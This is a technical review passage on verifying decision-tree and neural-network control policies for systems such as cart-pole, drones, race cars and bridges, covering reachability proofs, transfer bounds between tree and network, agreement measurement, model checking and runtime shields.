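One method for verifying a decision-tree policy tracks sets of states through continuous time. It begins with all the starting states and computes a set that encloses everything the system can reach before the next action. It then splits this set along the tree's thresholds, so that each piece has a single action, and repeats the process for each piece. The enclosures contain every reachable state but may also contain unreachable ones. If no enclosure contains an unsafe state, the system is safe, but if one does, the system may still be safe.

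Each control period can multiply the number of pieces by the number of leaves, so three leaves and 25 periods could produce about 850 billion pieces. In practice the set usually lies within one leaf, and it doesn't need to be cut when all the leaves it touches hold the same action. Schilling and colleagues report that the amount of computation depends less on the tree's size than on how often the set straddles a threshold. They also prove that no algorithm can settle every case when the controller runs for unlimited time, even for systems in which the action alone determines how the state changes.

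Individual cases can still be easy. For a five-node cart-pole tree, the method proved in under a minute that the pole's angle never exceeds 0.06. The proof uses the nonlinear equations of motion and holds for unlimited time, because eventually all newly reached states lay inside sets the analysis had already covered. In a preliminary attempt, the method failed on the harder task in which the pole starts hanging down.

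Schilling and colleagues also verified a 177-node tree for a drone with six state variables. An earlier study had verified the network that this tree imitates, but only after splitting the set of starting states into 16 parts, which took between 10 and 59 minutes each. Verifying the tree required no splitting. The paper reports the verification time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another, both far less than the network's total.

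*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends verification to policies that combine several trees. It groups states into a smaller set of abstract states and replaces the general SMT solver with Veritas, a tool built for tree ensembles.

### Ten steps against two hundred

*VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) tested how informative the ten-step cart-pole proof is. The researchers used VIPER to extract 21 trees with 2 to 128 leaves, then tried to verify that the pole and cart stay within their limits for 200 steps. Their verifier also tracks sets of states, here boxes, which match the shape of the leaves.

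None of the 21 trees passed. For 20 of them, König and colleagues confirmed the failure by finding starting states from which the tree fails before step 200. Three of the trees had nearly perfect returns and passed the ten-step check. One of these three failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 0.01% chance of including such a failure.

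This shows that neither a ten-step proof nor a high return is good evidence of safety over a full episode, even on a task whose reward stops at the first violation. It does not contradict the unlimited proof by Schilling and colleagues, which concerns a different tree.

Bastani and colleagues left automatic repair to future work. VESPA repairs trees by using the verifier's counterexamples as training data. In cart-pole, a violation is a poor state to start training from because the pole has already fallen too far. VESPA therefore traces each violation back by up to ten steps and starts half of the new training episodes from the states it finds. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the tree, and the verifier checks it again.

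König and colleagues applied this to trees they had trained directly by reinforcement learning, without a network to imitate. On cart-pole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7. Further training from ordinary starting states alone raised it to at least 85.2, so the counterexamples account for only part of the gain. The average return fell from 496 to 423 out of 500, and no tree reached 200 verified steps because the verifier ran out of memory. On a task where a car has to rock its way out of a valley, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car always reaches the top within 200 steps, compared with 46 of 60 without counterexamples.

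Policy extraction could query the network on the same states. This would add labels for failures that the tree's own episodes almost never reach, such as the one with 12 cases in 100 million. König and colleagues did not try this, and it would help only where the network acts correctly.

### Whether the comparison with networks is fair

The timings from Bastani and colleagues and from Schilling and colleagues suggest that trees are much easier to verify than networks. Kohler and colleagues object that such comparisons use different programs for the tree and the network. The difference in time reflects the quality of the software as well as the policies, so it is a poor measure of how interpretable each policy is. This matters less to an engineer who only needs a finished proof, but the gap will probably change as the tools improve.

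In their experiment, Kohler and colleagues verified only ReLU networks, all with the same tool. Each query specifies a range of states and a range of actions, and the tool determines whether any of those states leads to one of those actions. For LunarLander, an engineer might ask whether the lander ever pushes towards the ground when already close to it. Kohler and colleagues generated 500 random queries per task and recorded the times for those with the answer "no", because these rule out a danger. Verification time grew roughly exponentially with the size of the network's code and with the time it takes to compute an action.

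This supports using small policies, whether or not they are trees. However, the largest of these networks had only two layers of 16 units, and random queries may not resemble the safety requirements of a real system. Each query also covers a single decision, with no dynamics.

### Verifying the network directly

Tools for verifying neural networks have improved greatly since 2018. An annual friendly competition tests them on networks that control simulated systems over many steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools attempted 12 problems. The table shows some of the results, including the fastest proof for each listed problem that had one.

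| System | Hidden layers | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, 12 state variables | 3 of 64 units | reaches a set altitude within 5 seconds | proved in 33 seconds |
| Robot, ordinary training | 2 of 64 units | avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal | proved in 135 seconds |
| Robot, training for robustness | 2 of 64 units | the same | proved in 2.3 seconds |
| Cart-pole | not stated | settles within 8 seconds and stays there for 2 more | proved only for a smaller starting set |
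| Spacecraft docking | 2 of 256 units | obeys a speed limit that depends on distance | proved only for a smaller starting set |

The two robot controllers are the same size, but the second was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states, and its proof took about a sixtieth of the time. Training a network to be easy to verify can therefore be an alternative to extracting a tree. Three of the four tools also showed that the network for a simulated airplane violates its specification.

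The cart-pole proof used a starting set with each range reduced to 40% of its original width, which leaves under 3% of the original volume. Even so, it covers 500 steps of control by a network, while VESPA's trees averaged fewer than 100 verified steps from a larger starting set. Trees are therefore not always easier to verify. Schilling and colleagues explain that a network usually gives similar actions in similar states, which keeps a set of states together, while a tree can give opposite actions on the two sides of a threshold, so the verifier must split the set.

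Progress has recently been slow. The 2026 round of the competition reused the 12 problems from 2025, and the tools solved essentially the same ones. The main change was in speed, with one tool cutting its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. No network in the competition had more than a thousand units or five hidden layers, so the TORCS network that Verma and colleagues could not verify in 2018 would still be larger than any of them.

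For a small network with a few state variables, it is now reasonable to try verifying the network directly before extracting a tree, because a proof about the tree may not apply to the network.

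## Where a verified extraction and the network still differ

When the network stays deployed, a proof about the extracted tree is useful only if engineers can also learn something about the network from it. Z3 found a fault in VIPER's toy Pong tree, but it was harmless because the network did not share it. A network can also be unsafe in a state where its tree is safe, and no check of the tree will reveal that.

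### The transfer bound

Suppose a solver has shown that the tree reaches an unsafe state in at most a share p̂ of episodes. Start the tree and the network in the same state, in two copies of the simulator with the same random events, such as identical gusts of wind. As long as the two policies choose the same actions, both copies pass through the same states. An episode in which the network becomes unsafe and the tree does not must therefore contain a disagreement, so

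p_network ≤ p̂ + D,

where D is the probability that an episode contains at least one disagreement. D is at most the sum of the disagreement probabilities at each step. With H as the number of steps the property covers and ε as the average disagreement rate over those steps, this gives

p_network ≤ p̂ + Hε.

The disagreement rate ε can be measured on the states the tree visits or on the states the network visits. The first disagreement happens at the same step in both copies, so D is the same whichever policy is in control. The two values of ε can still differ widely, because they also count disagreements after the first. The smaller value gives the tighter bound.

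Guaranteeing that the network is at most one percentage point worse than the tree over 200 steps requires ε ≤ 0.01/200 = 0.00005, or at least 99.995% action agreement.

It is easier to estimate D directly by running the tree in the simulator, querying the network at every step, and counting the episodes that contain a disagreement. If D were 1% or more, the probability of seeing no disagreements in 300 independent episodes would be at most 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. So 300 episodes without a disagreement give the one-point guarantee with 95% confidence, using 60,000 queries. If one episode contains a disagreement, the engineer needs about 473 episodes in total.

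Running the network for 300 episodes without reaching an unsafe state would also show, with the same confidence, that the network is unsafe in less than 1% of episodes. This test needs no tree or solver, so for a single property, the proof adds little. The paired test has the advantage that one clean sample covers every property proved of the tree, including any proved later.

The bound is loose because it treats every disagreement as a disaster. A sharper calculation uses the telescoping argument behind Q-DAgger's loss, with the roles of tree and network swapped. Let c(s, a) be the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the controller takes action a in state s and the tree makes every later choice. The difference between the network's risk and the tree's is then exactly the expected sum of

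c(s, network's action) − c(s, tree's action)

over the states of an episode that the network controls. A tool that has already computed the tree's risk in every state could supply these values, so disagreements that leave the risk unchanged would count for nothing.

### Drone trees and the networks that fly the drones

Farooq and Iqbal prove the bound p̂ + Hε for their drone teams. With 97.9% agreement over 200 steps, Hε is 4.2, so the bound exceeds 1 and places no limit on the collision probability. Even 4.2 is too low, because the agreement is an average per drone. The simulated teams can diverge as soon as any of the five drones disagrees, which could make ε five times as large.

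Farooq and Iqbal compared the trees with the networks in an experiment where drones move on a 20 × 20 grid and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. They fitted the trees to a fixed set of 100,000 recorded decisions, without on-policy querying. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw observations matched the networks in only 78.2% of held-out rows. The researchers raised this to 97.9% by designing 50 candidate features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of neighbours in communication range. Each tree has about 1,800 tests.

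PRISM checked 18 properties, and 16 met their thresholds, including all five safety properties. To test whether these results also held for the networks, Farooq and Iqbal ran them for 10,000 episodes.

| Event | Tree model | Networks | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | ±0.09 |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% | ±0.26 |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | ±0.29 |
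| Team captures at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | ±0.25 |
| Team makes a coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | ±0.68 |
| Team captures all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% | ±0.98 |

The safety figures are close, but the networks did better than the tree model in all six cases. Each difference is at least slightly larger than its margin, so most are probably real, although Farooq and Iqbal describe them as within the confidence intervals. The model was too pessimistic each time, but nothing in the method ensures that it errs in that direction.

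The last line of the table is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. One property requires the team to capture all three targets with at least 70% probability, and another requires at least 50% within 200 steps. Episodes never last longer than 200 steps, so the two properties describe the same event. Yet the paper counts the 70% requirement as met and gives 43.8% for the other. It also reports a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks, which conflicts with 48.2% unless "success" means less than full capture.

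The collision figure depends on further approximations. A joint model of all the drones would be too large, so PRISM analysed them two at a time, with a statistical model estimated from 1,000 extra runs replacing the other drones, and added up the probabilities for all pairs. Farooq and Iqbal put the error of each pair's estimate at no more than 0.08 percentage points. For the 21 pairs in a team of seven, their worst-case total is 1.68 points, which is more than the entire 1% threshold, yet they conclude that the collision probability stays well below it. For the team of five, the errors for ten pairs could add 0.8 points to the 0.3%, giving 1.1%, which is also above the threshold.

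The true error may be much smaller. The 0.08 is how much the whole team's collision probability shifted in a test that halved the data, so multiplying it by the number of pairs probably overstates the error. A single test also does not establish a worst case.

Of the states where the tree and the network disagreed, 68% had at least three other drones within communication range, and only 7% had another drone within a distance of two. Farooq and Iqbal think this explains why the collision figures match better than the capture figures. This is plausible, but they do not report how often drones are within that distance of each other. If it is 7% of the time, disagreements are as common at close range as elsewhere. Even if only the close-range disagreements could affect collisions, the bound would still allow a difference of 200 × 0.021 × 0.07, or 29 percentage points.

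To get a more cautious result, they propose replacing each estimated probability with a 99% confidence interval and having PRISM use the worst value in it. They expect this to raise the collision figure from 0.3% to about 0.8%. The intervals would account for uncertainty about the neighbouring drones, but not for a network that differs from its tree in the same rare state every time.

### Sensors, tracks and steering

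The extracted policy and the network may differ far more outside the conditions in which their agreement was measured. Verma and colleagues tested this with the race-car programs from NDPS and the networks those programs imitate.

| Test | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of steering actions, CG-Speedway-1 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Spread of steering actions, Aalborg | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Distance with sensors blocked half the time, CG-Speedway-1 | 21 m | 1,976 m |
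| Distance with sensors blocked half the time, Aalborg | 71 m | 1,477 m |
| E-Road, after training on CG-Speedway-1 | crashed after 1,902 m | lap in 1:51.59 |
| Ruudskogen, after training on Aalborg | crashed after 3,232 m | lap in 3:19.77 |

On CG-Speedway-1, the track where the program learned to imitate the network, the standard deviation of the steering actions over a whole race differs between the two by a factor of more than four. Verma and colleagues' proof that a steering program is smooth therefore does not apply to the network, which probably lacks that smoothness.

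In the sensor test, the simulator randomly withheld the readings for engine speed and track position. Verma and colleagues chose these two because the programs depend on them, so the test should have been especially hard for the programs. The networks nevertheless crashed almost at once. On two further unfamiliar tracks, the programs also finished and the networks crashed.

These results would please engineers who want to replace the network with the program, but the program can mislead anyone using it to predict what the network will do. Someone who saw the program finish E-Road would wrongly conclude that the network can drive there too. The comparison involves very few trained models, so the size of the gap may not be typical.

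### Labels from states the network never visits

On-policy querying has a drawback when the tree stands in for the network, because it collects labels in states that the network may never reach by itself. Those labels may be poor, and the tree uses some of its limited number of tests to copy them.

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, measured how badly networks can act in unfamiliar states. They trained 160 networks to control four simulated robots. Each network then took over partway through another network's successful run, so a good controller could continue from every starting state. The table shows how often the robot fell when both networks were trained with the same algorithm, PPO.

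| Robot | Network's usual failure rate | After taking over from another network |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Ant has four legs and rarely falls, which probably explains the last line. On the humanoid robot, each network held the upper body in a different posture, and the states that different networks visited hardly overlapped. Training the networks to tolerate disturbed observations did not solve the problem.

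This evidence is indirect. A tree that imitates a network should stay closer to it than an independently trained network does, so the labels that DAgger collects are probably better than these failure rates suggest. But a tree in an early round can still differ greatly from the network.

VIPER's weights may also be unreliable, because they depend on the network's estimates of future reward. Lan and colleagues examined humanoid networks trained with SAC, another standard algorithm. The networks' value estimates averaged 590 in states they reached themselves but 305 in unfamiliar states, even though they went on to do well from those unfamiliar states. Estimates that far off could make VIPER emphasise the wrong states.

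One remedy is to train the oracle better. Lan and colleagues started some training episodes from states the network had visited earlier in training. For SAC, this cut the failure rate after a takeover more than threefold in most settings, without hurting ordinary performance. A network trained this way should also be a better teacher for a tree.

The wasted tests are a separate problem that arises even if every label is good. Suppose a tree has room for one more test. One candidate would correct 4% of the rows from episodes the network controls, and another would correct 3% of the rows from episodes the tree controls. After ten equal rounds in which the network controlled only the first round, the candidates correct 0.4% and 2.7% of the whole dataset. CART will probably choose the second candidate, which does not improve agreement in the network's own states. If the network controls half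 of all episodes, the figures become 2% and 1.5%, and CART will probably choose the first candidate instead. Someone building a stand-in for the network should therefore keep adding episodes it controls throughout the loop.

There is little direct evidence on how large this loss in agreement is. The Pong experiment by Li and colleagues compared state distributions, not agreement. A proper test would be to fit trees of the same size with and without on-policy data and compare their agreement with the network on new episodes from the network.

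Verification needs some on-policy data, because a solver that checks a property over many steps puts the tree in control and so explores the states the tree reaches. For the first lane-keeping tree, the solver would report a violation after a 0.4° gust, even though the network corrects such gusts.

### Explanations built on distilled trees

The same tension affects trees used to explain a network. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* uses its DAgger tree to explain one decision at a time. It takes the tests on the current state's path from the root to the leaf, turns them into sentences with a template, and gives them to a language model to write the explanation.

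The main experiments simulate a rescue in a building with 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. In some states, an agent that explores every room first would take the same action as one that rescues as it goes. When the agent was exploring first, GPT-4 named the right strategy in 90% of these ambiguous cases if it was given the tree's path. Without the path, it assumed that a rescue agent would be rescuing, and named the right strategy in none of them.

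In a study with 29 people, participants predicted the agent's next action more accurately with these explanations than without any. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from their accuracy with a human expert's explanations.

These results show that the path is a good way to tell a language model what a tree does, but not that the explanations are true of a neural network. The researchers used agents with hand-written rules, such as "explore all rooms before clearing rubble", so that they had correct answers to compare the explanations with. A tree can probably copy such rules almost perfectly, so the experiments largely avoid cases where the tree and the original policy differ. The researchers acknowledge that there is no guarantee that an explanation reflects the agent's actual decision process.

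Users are unlikely to notice when an explanation does not match the agent's strategy. Study participants could not reliably identify false statements in the explanations, and some preferred explanations that contradicted the agent's strategy, saying they would make sense for a different agent.

On-policy data can also change the explanation a reader takes from a tree for an ordinary decision. When a gust turns the car 1° to the right, the path in the first lane-keeping tree is "heading above 0.5°, so steer left". In the third tree, whose training data includes on-policy data, the path is "offset not above 0.105 m, heading above 0.25°, so steer left". Both trees give the network's action. The offset condition is there only because the car drifted towards the edge of the lane under an earlier tree, but a reader may think it was a reason for this correction.

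On-policy data is more of an advantage for hypothetical questions. *Understanding Your Agent* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same method, lets users ask what the agent would do if some feature of the situation were different. A tree fitted with DAgger has labels from a wider range of states, so it is more likely to cover the imagined one. But the language model is given only the path for the current state, and the imagined state may belong on another branch. If the network is available, querying it in the imagined state gives its actual action, and the tree is needed only to suggest a reason.

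### Which states to use when measuring agreement

A single agreement figure can hide all of these problems. The second lane-keeping tree matches the network in all 200 rows of the network's drive, which suggests a perfect copy. On its own drive in round 3, the tree drifts into states where it acts wrongly, and it matches the network in only 41 of 130 rows (32%).

When a tree stands in for the network, its agreement with the network is worth reporting on both the states the network visits and the states the tree visits. The first figure indicates how well the tree describes the network's normal behaviour, and the second indicates whether the network would share the behaviour a solver examines when it explores the tree's states. If the second figure is much lower, the tree is leaving the network's usual states, and a proof or counterexample found for the tree may not apply to the network.

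Both measurements need fresh episodes, because neighbouring steps of one episode are nearly identical and a random split of recorded rows puts near-copies of the training rows into the test set. It also helps to report the share of episodes without a disagreement, which the transfer bound uses directly. If the network might encounter blocked sensors or a new track, it helps to repeat the measurement under those conditions. Return has to be measured separately, as the corridor example showed.

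### Checking the network's own chain of states

In some systems, engineers can avoid the transfer problem by checking the network without a tree. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) does this for models with finitely many states. Starting from the initial state, the tool queries the network for its action and adds every state that can follow, with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is a Markov chain, a model with probabilities but no remaining choices. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability of an unsafe event in this chain.

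The network can have any architecture, because the tool only needs its outputs. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) applied the method to a network with four hidden layers of 512 units that plans the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. The full model has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain that the network induces has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. The probability that a bridge fails is 3.55% under the network's policy and zero under the best possible policy. These figures are exact for this model and apply to the network itself, but they do not describe real bridges, because the deterioration rates are artificial.

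The chain can also help explain the network. Gross replaced bridge 1's exact condition rating in the network's input with one of three rough categories and rebuilt the chain. The failure probability hardly changed, from 3.547% to 3.542%, even though the network's output was more sensitive to this bridge's rating than to the ratings of the other two. A distilled tree might have shown that the network uses bridge 1's rating, but not that the exact rating has almost no effect on the failure probability.

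The number of reachable states limits the method. Gross and colleagues tested it on grids with moving obstacles. A 10 × 10 grid produced a chain of a million states, which Storm could check on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. A 12 × 12 grid produced almost three million, and the check failed. The method also requires discrete states and actions and a policy without memory. Farooq and Iqbal rejected it for their drones because it could not handle several communicating agents.

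*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the method to networks that sample their actions from a probability distribution. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to medical treatment. If the chain is small enough to build, there is little reason to verify a tree in place of the network, though a tree may still be easier to read.

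### Running the verified program as a shield

For continuous systems, another option is to run the verified program alongside the network. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) extract a program, prove it safe, and use it to override the network when necessary.

The extraction uses on-policy querying. A random search adjusts the numbers in a simple formula, runs the resulting program, and compares its actions with the network's in the states the program reaches. Unsafe states carry a large penalty. For a pendulum that must stay upright, the search found

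force = −12.05 · angle − 5.87 · angular velocity.

A solver then looks for an invariant, a region that contains every starting state and no unsafe ones, and that the program never leaves once inside. If it finds none, the method tries a smaller set of starting states, then extracts more programs for the rest and joins all the programs with if-then-else rules.

While the system runs, the shield predicts the next state from the network's proposed action. If that state lies inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program acts, and the proof ensures that its action keeps the system inside. The combination is therefore safe however often the network and the program disagree, and their agreement affects only how often the program steps in.

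Zhu and colleagues tested 15 systems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. They proved a program safe for all 15, yet the network alone reached unsafe states in eight of them. The table shows five of these eight.

| System | Unsafe runs, network alone | Interventions by the shield | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 182 | 185 | 7.2 | 9.8 |
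| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Platoon of eight cars | 40 | 1,080 | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

This is the clearest evidence that a verified extraction can come from an unsafe network. The difference in safety is partly deliberate, because the penalty for unsafe states made the programs safer than pure imitations would have been. The shield prevented all of the unsafe runs. The shielded network also settled faster than the program alone in all 15 systems, which is a good reason to keep the network.

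Interventions are usually rare. Even for the oscillator, they made up less than 2% of the five million decisions, though about a quarter of the interventions were unnecessary. The shield added 21% to the oscillator's running time and less than 10% to that of the other systems.

An intervention can leave the network in a state it handles poorly. In the platoon, the network often output another unsafe action right after a correction, so the program had to intervene several times in a row before the network could safely continue. This resembles the failures that Lan and colleagues found when one network took over from another.

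A shield also depends on an accurate model of the system, because it must predict the next state. The model can include disturbances, but only within limits set in advance. When conditions change, engineers can extract and verify a new program without retraining the network. Zhu and colleagues lengthened the pole in cart-pole by 15 cm, and the network then failed in three of 1,000 runs. A new shield prevented all three failures with eight interventions.

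Later work tries to make shields that need less computation and intervene less. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) uses counterexamples to guide the search for a shield program. It also describes an earlier method, REVEL, that uses the shield's interventions as imitation data to improve the network.
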